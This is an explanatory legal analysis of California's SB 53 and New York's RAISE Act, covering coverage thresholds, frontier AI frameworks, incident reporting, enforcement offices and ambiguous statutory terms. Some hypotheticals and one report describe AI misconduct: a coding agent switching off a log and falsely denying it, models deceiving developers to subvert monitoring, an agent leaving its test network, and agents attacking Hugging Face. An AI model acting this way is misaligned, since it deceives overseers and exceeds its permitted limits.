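# Who interprets frontier AI framework obligations under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

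## What do the two laws require, and which state offices carry them out?

California and New York have laws requiring the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a plan for guarding against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois now also has a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers all three states.

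Neither California nor New York sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) makes this point about California, and the New York text has no such standard either. The developer chooses its own tests and safeguards, and the state can penalize it for failing to publish them, misdescribing them or not following them. Much therefore depends on the meaning of a few statutory terms, above all "catastrophic risk" (roughly, a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds). The two laws define that term in nearly the same words but assign quite different offices to apply it.

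### Which developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same two numerical thresholds to determine coverage.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run intended to use that much computing power, even if it has not finished the model.

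The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company counts as large. A start-up that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large in 2027, and until then it has only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

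New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. SB 53 has neither provision. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that SB 53 may apply to developers based outside California because it has no geographical limit.

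### What a developer has to do

The central duty falls on large frontier developers alone. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Both laws list the same ten topics for it. Among them are:

- the thresholds at which the developer will treat a model as capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it will then apply;
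- its use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model;
- the risks from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

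The two states' framework requirements, which Morrison Foerster calls identical, cover the same topics but differ slightly in wording. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" those topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Somebody with authority would have to decide whether a vague framework could satisfy the California text but fail the New York one.

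Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken to meet the framework. The system cards that companies already publish with new models satisfy the requirement if they contain this information. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full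 text for five years.

Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company triggers no transparency report. However, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and notifies the state in writing, while in New York the developer must request one and get the state's agreement.

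All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

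Both states' reporting forms must require the developer to explain why the event qualifies, so the developer is the first to officially interpret the definition, and does so under time pressure.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, while New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one did. Suppose a company's engineers find logs on March 1 that give them good reason to think a model has deceived them in the way just described, and they confirm it on March 8. New York's deadline is March 4. California's is March 16 if finding the logs counts as discovery, or March 23 if discovery requires confirmation. SB 53 does not define discovery, so its text does not settle which date applies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require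 the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

Finally, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

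Each state has one sizable requirement that the other lacks. SB 53 protects whistleblowers by barring frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger or a breach of the law to recipients such as the Attorney General. New York requires every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement about its identity, ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme.

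### Who receives the reports and who can sue

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue separately under the part of SB 53 in the state's Labor Code. Each year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

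In New York, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The statute doesn't name the office, but the department has called it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, and opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

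On November 17, 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also cover other laws, including ones on chatbots and intimate images. It will handle lawsuits over frontier frameworks, but incident reports will go to a separate agency, the DFS office. That office must consider passing reports to the Attorney General "as appropriate", but it decides whether to do so.

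| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | The DFS office |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the DFS office for disclosure statements and unpaid assessments |
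| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; separately, $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement |
| Power to make regulations | Narrow: the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting standards that developers can follow instead | General: the DFS office may adopt regulations "to implement" the act, and may also designate federal standards |
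| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

New York's $1,000 a day is a flat rate, which the DFS office may impose after notice and a hearing. The $1 million and $3 million figures are ceilings on what the Attorney General can recover, and in both states the amount depends on how severe the violation was. Both states penalize the same failures: not publishing or sending a required document in compliant form, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. Both penalty provisions name only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General cannot use them to fine a smaller frontier developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, even though it has a legal duty to do so.

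Both laws set a maximum penalty per violation, but neither defines a single violation. It is therefore unclear whether a company that breaks a commitment in its framework every day for a month has committed one violation or thirty. The distinction matters more in New York, where repeat violations carry a higher maximum penalty.

The public will not see most of what the receiving offices do, because both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. The public will instead get an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information, beginning on January 1, 2027 in California and a year later in New York. If one of these offices starts treating some class of events as outside the definition of a critical safety incident, other developers may have no way to find out unless the office tells them.

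California's arrangements could change. StateScoop reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state officials to speed up a new system for independent audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. The state released next steps on mandatory standards and oversight on November 18 (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). However, the duties above come from SB 53 as passed, and an executive order cannot amend a statute.

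### How New York replaced its own act

The RAISE Act has had two texts, and many online descriptions are of the wrong one. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the original bill in June 2025 and Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. The law firm Davis Polk explains that she signed on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments to bring the act closer to California's law. New York lawyers call this a chapter amendment. Hochul said the result builds on California's law and creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as CIO Dive reported at the time.

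The amending bill, S8828, was introduced on January 6, 2026. It passed its second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. It repealed the whole original article and replaced it with a new one. The original had defined a large developer by its spending on computing power, but S8828 adopted California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation (originally $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (originally $30 million). It moved the start date from the ninetieth day after the act became law to January 1, 2027.

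The threshold of $100 million in computing costs comes from the replaced text. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work, gives that figure, which was correct when the article appeared. Summaries of the current text can also contain errors. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds to the definition of catastrophic risk a phrase about "materially increased catastrophic risk" that the act uses only for critical safety incidents. This small mistake would narrow the definition if anyone relied on it.

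### How a legal term gets an official meaning

Statutes often use words that leave unclear which cases they cover, and officials and judges have several ways of deciding. For example, if a city ordinance forbids "excessive noise" after ten at night, they may have to decide whether a bar with a powerful sound system violates it.

If the ordinance lets the city's health department make rules, the department can publish a draft, take public comments and adopt a **regulation** under which noise is excessive above 55 decibels at the nearest bedroom window. That limit is then as binding as the ordinance. A bar whose noise measures 60 decibels there is in breach, and a judge will apply the limit unless the department went beyond its power or skipped a required step.

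The department might instead post a notice on its website saying that it considers bass audible across the street excessive. This is **guidance**. It is not binding by itself, but the bar's owner would be unwise to ignore it, because it shows how the department thinks. The owner can still argue in court that the department has misread the ordinance. How much weight the judge should give the department's view is a separate question, which lawyers call deference.

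The city attorney has **enforcement discretion**, the power to choose whom to sue. If the city attorney has sued six bars and never a wedding hall, wedding hall owners will conclude that they won't be sued, and for now they may be right. These choices affect how people behave, but they don't settle what the law's words mean, so the next city attorney can sue a wedding hall over the same music. A settlement also leaves the meaning open, because no judge has ruled on it.

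A **court judgment** fixes a meaning, at least for the parties. If a judge fines the bar and holds that vibration through a shared wall counts as noise, the owner is bound by that reading. If an appeals court agrees in a published opinion, the trial courts below it generally have to follow that reading in later cases. But a court can interpret the rule only if somebody sues and the two sides don't settle, and the answer may take years.

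Frontier developers may be unsure what terms like "catastrophic risk" and "discovering" mean in these laws. In both states, the Attorney General can choose which cases to bring, and courts can decide them. The remaining questions are whether anyone in California can issue regulations or guidance on what SB 53's terms mean, and how far New York's DFS office can go in defining the RAISE Act's terms before a court stops it.

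## Which terms in the laws can be read in more than one way?

Most duties in the two laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", so a narrower reading of the term would narrow those duties. Large developers must set thresholds for catastrophic risk, summarize their assessments of it and avoid misleading statements about it. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident also refer to it.

Both definitions require a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

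- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The current RAISE Act comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which has almost the same wording as California's SB 53. The two laws therefore share ambiguities, although officials in each state may resolve them differently.

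### How likely the harm must be and how much the model must add

Neither law specifies who must be able to foresee the risk. It might be the developer, judging by its own tests, or any competent developer who keeps up with the field. For example, outside researchers might publish a way to extract weapons advice from models of a common design, and a company that uses the design might never check its own model. If only the company's own findings matter, it can keep the risk from counting as foreseeable by not testing for it. That is a good reason to prefer the competent-developer standard, but neither law's text requires it.

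"Material" could mean fairly likely, or it could mean serious given both the likelihood and the size of the harm. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The company might call that chance too remote to be material. The Attorney General might answer that the expected toll is 100 deaths (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000), twice the number in the statute. But by that method, almost any speculative story about extinction would make a model a catastrophic risk, since even a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 800. A workable reading probably needs a minimum probability too, and neither law sets one.

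"Catastrophic risk" can also mean the risk before or after a developer's safeguards. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If the developer announces that the model poses no catastrophic risk, the statement may be true with the filter and false without it. The framework rules seem to cover both readings, since developers must identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and then apply mitigations, but the ban on misleading statements has no such separate steps.

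"Materially contribute" could mean that the harm would not have happened without the model, or that the model helped significantly. Suppose a trained chemist planning an attack gets stuck on a step that would take three more months to solve alone, and a model solves it in an afternoon. The model materially contributed under the second reading but not the first, because the attack would have happened anyway. New York's law expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, but the clause does not help a court decide when to accept that argument. SB 53 has no such clause, though nothing in it stops a developer from making the same argument.

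### Counting deaths, injuries and dollars

The natural reading of "more than 50 people" adds deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would pass the threshold. The phrase could also be read to require more than 50 of one or the other. Official paraphrases are a poor guide here. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the full definition but summarizes it as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which omits injuries.

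Neither law defines "serious injury". Both use "bodily injury" for critical safety incidents and "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour alert. The drafters specified physical harm in those rules, which suggests that "serious injury" also covers severe psychological injury and that such injuries count towards the 50-person threshold. The opposing view is that the three terms are loose synonyms. The difference would matter if an unsupervised model blackmailed thousands of people and left 60 of them with severe psychiatric illness but no physical injury.

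Property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen cryptocurrency can count toward the financial threshold. Both laws exclude "the loss of value of equity", so a fall in share prices doesn't count. If an unsupervised AI cyberattack causes $1.2 billion in losses, including $700 million in share value, the countable loss is $500 million, half the $1 billion threshold.

Even that figure may be too high if it includes sales that the victims missed while their systems were down. A bigger attack might cost $1.9 billion, or $1.2 billion after subtracting the same $700 million in share value. If $400 million of that remainder is missed sales, the attack passes the threshold for someone who considers a missed sale a loss of property, but not for someone who doesn't and so counts only $800 million.

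The equity exclusion is also ambiguous. If a model steals $1.1 billion of shares from brokerage accounts, the shares may be worth as much as before. Read literally, the exclusion covers only a fall in value, so the theft counts. A developer could reply that the owners have still lost the value of their equity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the exclusion more loosely, as exempting "risks that would result in loss of the value of equity". Taken at face value, this would exempt the entire $1.9 billion attack because the victims' shares fell, whereas the enacted text leaves only the equity loss out of the count.

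The definition of catastrophic risk concerns harm that could happen, so a loss of $500 million doesn't rule out such a risk. An attack that stopped at $500 million by luck may have had a material chance of passing $1 billion.

The phrase "single incident" can be read in more than one way because it doesn't specify which losses to count together. For example, a model might attack 40 hospitals in one week with the same malicious code, costing each hospital $30 million. The loss is $1.2 billion if the whole campaign is one incident, but only $30 million per incident if each break-in counts separately. Counting break-ins separately would exclude some of the most plausible large harms, since copies of one model can act in many places at once. But there must be some limit on which attacks can be grouped into one incident, or the word "single" would have no effect.

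The word order is also ambiguous. "Arising from a single incident" comes directly after "property", so a lawyer could argue that it limits only property damage. Deaths would then count even if they came from separate incidents and involved none of the listed kinds of conduct, so a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over a year could pose a catastrophic risk. This reading is strained, since the list starts with weapons whose main danger is to life, but the grammar allows it.

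### What the model must do

"Expert-level assistance" may refer to the quality of the advice or to its effect on the person who gets it. If a model tells a weapons chemist what every weapons chemist knows, the advice is expert but hardly helps. A beginner may end up able to do what previously only experts could if the model keeps correcting their mistakes, even if no single answer is expert-level.

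Whether a cyberattack or crime is covered depends partly on whether the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An operator who approves 4,000 of an agent's actions overnight without reading them is nominally supervising it. It is doubtful that this supervision is meaningful, but a company could argue that it is because the operator was able to stop the agent at any time.

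The meaning of "oversight" matters more when the human directing the model is the criminal. Suppose a gang closely directs a model as it shuts down a power grid. If any human direction counts as oversight, the attack falls outside this part of the definition, however much damage it does. If oversight means trying to keep the model within proper bounds, the gang provides none and the attack falls within it. The ordinary meaning of "supervision" favors excluding the attack. However, the California Legislature included "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in its findings about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and it instructed readers to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. New York's version of that finding omits the examples, so someone arguing for including the attack there would have less to cite.

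Neither law defines "cyberattack." A model might use a password that nobody gave it to read private files without damaging anything. That would be a cyberattack if the term covers any unauthorized access, but not if it requires damage or disruption.

The list of crimes raises the question of intent. A human who sends $1.1 billion to the wrong account by mistake commits no theft. If an AI payment agent does the same, someone has to decide whether its actions alone are enough to count as theft or whether there must also be evidence of something like a dishonest purpose, perhaps in its reasoning logs. The list also includes murder but not manslaughter, so it may not cover an agent that turns off a hospital's ventilation to save energy and kills 60 patients, which might be manslaughter if a human did it.

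Finally, "evading" control could require a model to get around a barrier, or it could cover any escape from the limits people set. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to stay inside a test network but accidentally leave an internet connection open, which the agent then uses. The agent got around no barrier, so only the more inclusive reading would cover this case, because the agent went where it was told not to go and its developer no longer controls what it does there.

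### What the laws leave out

Both definitions have three exclusions, and each has a disputable boundary.

| Excluded source of risk | Two readings | A case on which they part |
|---|---|---|
| Information that people can also find, "in a substantially similar form", in a public source that is not a foundation model | The separate facts must be public, or the assembled instructions must be | Forty papers each describe one step in making a toxin, and a model combines the steps into a procedure that nobody has published |
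| Lawful activity of the federal government | Only the acts of federal agencies, or also the acts of contractors working for them | A private company runs a model in a cyber operation for the military |
| Harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute | Compare the model's part with the whole attack, or ask whether the attack needed it | A model writes the email that lets a hacking program in, and the program does all the damage |

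The exclusion for public information is also ambiguous when the information came from a chatbot. If someone copies dangerous instructions from a chatbot onto a blog, the source could be the blog, which is not a foundation model, or the chatbot. If the blog counts as the source, the exclusion would cover every later model that outputs the same instructions.

The main definition requires the developer's conduct, such as its storage of the model, to contribute materially to the harm, while the exclusion for other software concerns the contribution of the model itself. The exclusion still looks redundant, because the definition already requires a material contribution. A developer might argue that the exclusion must have some effect, and that the law therefore requires a stronger causal link to the harm when the model is a minor part of a larger system.

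In addition to the federal exclusion in the table, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. A company could therefore rely on its contract as a defense even if its own activity were not "activity of the federal government".

### Which events a developer must report

One kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Neither law specifies how much harm. Suppose an unsupervised model hacks into a water system and makes 12 people ill, when it could easily have poisoned thousands. If a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm exceeds the thresholds, the developer has nothing to report under this heading. If it materializes as soon as the dangerous conduct causes some of the feared harm, the developer must report the incident.

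The threshold reading fits the definition more neatly. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in losses, so it seems to materialize when harm or losses exceed those amounts. But the provision refers only to "harm", without a number. The Legislature's findings also describe incident reports as a way to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a report filed up to 15 days after a mass poisoning would add little to what officials already knew from news coverage. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The any-harm reading would serve that aim better.

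The legislative history doesn't settle which reading is correct. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", but both readings require actual harm. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. This fits a narrow reading of the current text better, although officials may also want to expand a rule that they merely find unclear. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California has already had to apply its reporting threshold to an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that the attack did not meet it.

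In the example of the $1.2 billion cyberattack, the threshold reading requires no report because the countable loss is $500 million. The any-harm reading requires a report if there was a foreseeable and material risk of losing more than $1 billion in countable property.

Theft of a model's weights is an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and uses the copy eight months later in an attack that injures someone, the developer could say that the injury resulted from the later decision to attack. The state could say that it resulted from the theft, because the theft made the attack possible. Under the state's reading, a theft can become reportable long after the developer has closed its investigation.

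A "loss of control" causing death or bodily injury does not have to cause large-scale harm. Suppose a model operates a robotic arm in a warehouse, its connection fails, and the arm keeps moving and breaks a worker's wrist. If "loss of control" means the same as "evading" control in the definition of catastrophic risk, this is an ordinary industrial accident. But the drafters chose different words, and in the everyday sense the operator plainly lost control. On that reading, developers could have to report many minor accidents.

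The remaining kind of incident, a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, requires no injury, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This could mean that the deception itself raised the risk, or that it revealed a higher risk from the model. Suppose a coding agent switches off a log for ten minutes to finish a routine job and then falsely denies it. Those ten minutes probably didn't make a catastrophe more likely. But if millions of people use a model that is willing to lie to its developer about monitoring, the risk may be much higher than the developer had thought. The verb "demonstrates" favors the second reading, since an event can demonstrate a danger without creating it.

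Even people who agree on that approach may disagree about the size of the increase. Suppose the developer had put the annual chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and now puts it at 1 in 10,000. The risk is ten times as high, but it has risen by only 0.009 percentage points. Neither law specifies whether to measure the increase as a ratio or a difference, or whether to measure it from the developer's last published assessment or its private estimate the day before.

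The exception for deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" can be read in two ways. Read literally, it doesn't apply if a model unexpectedly deceives its monitors during a test of hacking skill, because that test isn't designed to elicit deception. A developer might answer that any adversarial safety test is designed to bring out bad behavior. I think the literal reading fits the text better, because "this behavior" can only refer to the deception.

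### The whistleblower chapter's wider definitions

SB 53 defines both terms a second time, in the Labor Code chapter that protects whistleblowers. That chapter uses "foundation model", which means a general-purpose AI model of any size, wherever the main chapter uses "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore invoke the whistleblower chapter over a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even if the company has no duty to report anything about it.

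The Labor Code version also treats unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum amount. The chapter protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it covers a security engineer whose only job is to stop thieves from using stolen weights for bank fraud. The engineer might not be covered under the main chapter's definition, which requires death or bodily injury.

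It is less clear whether the theft of weights alone qualifies. The developer still has its own copy, so it has arguably lost no property. But a secret model is worth less once a rival has it, which could count as damage to property. The main chapter defines property as tangible or intangible, while the Labor Code chapter does not define it.

To be protected, an employee who discloses information must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the main chapter, or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". An employee who warns that a model could steal $2 billion from banks has described a catastrophic risk by the dollar measure, but it is debatable whether a purely financial loss endangers public health or safety.

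Whistleblowers can bring their own lawsuits, so a judge might have to interpret "catastrophic risk" in an employment case before the Attorney General sues anyone. A later court would then have to decide whether that interpretation applies to the nearly identical wording in the main chapter.

### Models below the computing threshold

The definition of a frontier model seems more exact than the others because it sets a numerical threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The developer has to add up the operations from all stages of training, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run, 1.5 × 10^25 on further general training and 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model even though no single stage reaches the threshold.

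It is harder to decide whether to count computing that went into a different model. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose the large model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 3 × 10^25. The small model is well below the threshold if only its own training counts, and far above it if the large model's training counts too. The text refers to the original run and modifications to a "preceding foundation model", which doesn't obviously describe the large model here. A middle position would count the operations the large model used to generate the answers, but not those used to train it.

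Companies that modify other firms' models pose a similar problem. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen. If the computing power used to train the original model counts towards the threshold, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough version for customer service. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could offer near-frontier models with little oversight by fine-tuning ones that others have published. The definition of a frontier developer partly answers the question. It covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and a company that only fine-tunes a model has not used the power that went into training the original. On this reading, neither Airbnb nor Cursor would count as a frontier developer.

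Lawfare suggests that California's Department of Technology could update the definition to reach a compromise. The statute only lets the department recommend changes to the Legislature, and the department invited public comments for that purpose until June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

The largest problem is that some of the best models may no longer need 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that these included models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning. If it had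 been left out, the legal total could still have been above 10^26 operations.

Outsiders have trouble telling which models are covered. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. He now guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the threshold and that the Mythos and Fable models are above it. The transparency reports that each law requires don't have to include the amount of computing, so they wouldn't settle the matter.

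Because Kaplan's statement concerns "most" models, Anthropic has presumably trained at least one above the threshold, which makes it a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It therefore needs a framework, but only for its frontier models. For a Claude model below the threshold, neither state requires a transparency report, a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use or a report of a critical safety incident. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models voluntarily, while New York's reporting section has no equivalent. California's whistleblower chapter still applies in full and is the main part of either law that applies to such a model.

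A company can be a frontier developer because of the computing power it intends to use, even if the model it releases is not a frontier model. A company that starts a training run intended to reach 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer. If it is satisfied with the model at 6 × 10^25 and stops there, it can release that model without a transparency report, because the model never passed the 10^26 threshold. A rival that matched the best Claude models without ever starting a run meant to pass that threshold would have no obligations under either law, including under SB 53's special chapter on whistleblower protection.

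The California Legislature anticipated that further laws might be necessary for models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier". Models at the frontier that use less computing are a different problem. Liberal construction can't solve it, because a judge can read a word like "material" broadly but can't treat 8 × 10^25 as more than 10^26.

A developer could still promise to apply its framework to all its models, including those below the threshold. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but both laws define that framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, which come only from frontier models. One could argue that a promise about a smaller model is therefore outside the legal framework, even if it appears in the same document. One could also argue that a company must follow the whole document it published.

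## Who decides what a developer's own framework means?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, so the developer has to obey its own framework as well as the statute. If it doesn't comply with the framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and a judge would then have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote.

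Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that scores above 60% on a test of virus-handling skill until two outside laboratories have checked the safeguards. A model scores 64%, and the company releases it after a university laboratory and a laboratory owned by its parent company check the safeguards. Neither statute mentions virus tests or outside laboratories. But if the parent's laboratory doesn't count as "outside", the company has broken the law, while a rival that never made the promise could release the same model legally.

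The company decides first whether the parent's laboratory counts. It also chose the test and the 60% threshold, because the California Legislature asked only for thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and New York copied the phrase. No official has to approve the company's conclusion before the release. Outsiders can complain afterward. SB 53's whistleblower chapter can also protect a safety employee who reasonably believes that the company broke its framework and reports it, even if a court later agrees with the company.

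A December 2025 Lawfare article urged state officials to settle the ambiguous terms in California's AI laws early. Officials can't easily do that for the frameworks, because each company writes its own and can change the wording.

### Changing the framework

Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit AI watchdog the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 requires very little of developers. He summed up the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", being honest about it and changing it as needed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

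A developer can change its framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law sets a standard for the justification, so "our competitors have dropped this safeguard" might be enough. Requiring a reason is still an improvement, since *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. Companies also make their frameworks stricter. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that version introduced an earlier set of warning levels and a higher security standard for misuse risks.

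The 30 days run from the change, so a company can act on a new rule before the public sees it. A company might decide on June 1 to drop its outside-laboratory rule, release a model on June 10 without the checks, and publish the new framework on July 1. It could argue that the rule ended on June 1 and that it published in time. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the framework on its website, which still contained the rule on June 10. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, since publishing a framework is of little use if the published version may already be out of date. But neither statute specifies when a change takes effect.

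A company that amends its framework after a release is in a weaker position, because nothing in either law lets a new version excuse a breach of the old one.

Developers can also restrict their own power to amend their frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI designates as its framework under SB 53, commits the company to presenting material updates to a board committee for oversight. If OpenAI skipped that step, it would break its own framework, although SB 53 doesn't require the step.

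### "Approaches" in California, "handles" in New York

California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The difference could matter for one of these topics, the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", possibly including independent evaluators, but it doesn't commit to when evaluators will be involved, what access they will get or whether their findings can delay a release. This is probably an adequate description of how OpenAI approaches outside evaluation, but it is doubtful that it describes in detail how OpenAI handles it.

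A regulator relying on New York's wording could argue that "in detail" must add something, so a framework might have to name the tests, the scores that count as crossing a threshold and the people who decide. "Handles" also suggests a current practice, whereas a company can have an approach to something it has never done. A developer that never uses outside evaluators might comply with California's law by writing that it relies on its own staff. An analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, written for the California Assembly, supports this lenient reading. According to the analysis, the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

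The two laws could also be read alike. New York replaced its original act partly to match California's, so a developer could argue that the legislature didn't mean to create a stricter regime by changing a few words. California's law may also be more demanding than the word "approaches" suggests. The California Legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was not always "consistent and sufficient", and called for "standardized, and objective reporting". The Attorney General could cite that finding against a framework too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had followed it. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make.

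The choice matters because the framework is binding. A company can much more easily break a commitment that names a test, a passing score and a deadline than a promise to test its models "as appropriate". SB 53 therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. New York's "in detail" requirement calls for specifics, and if a developer publishes one framework for both states, any detail it adds for New York will also bind it in California.

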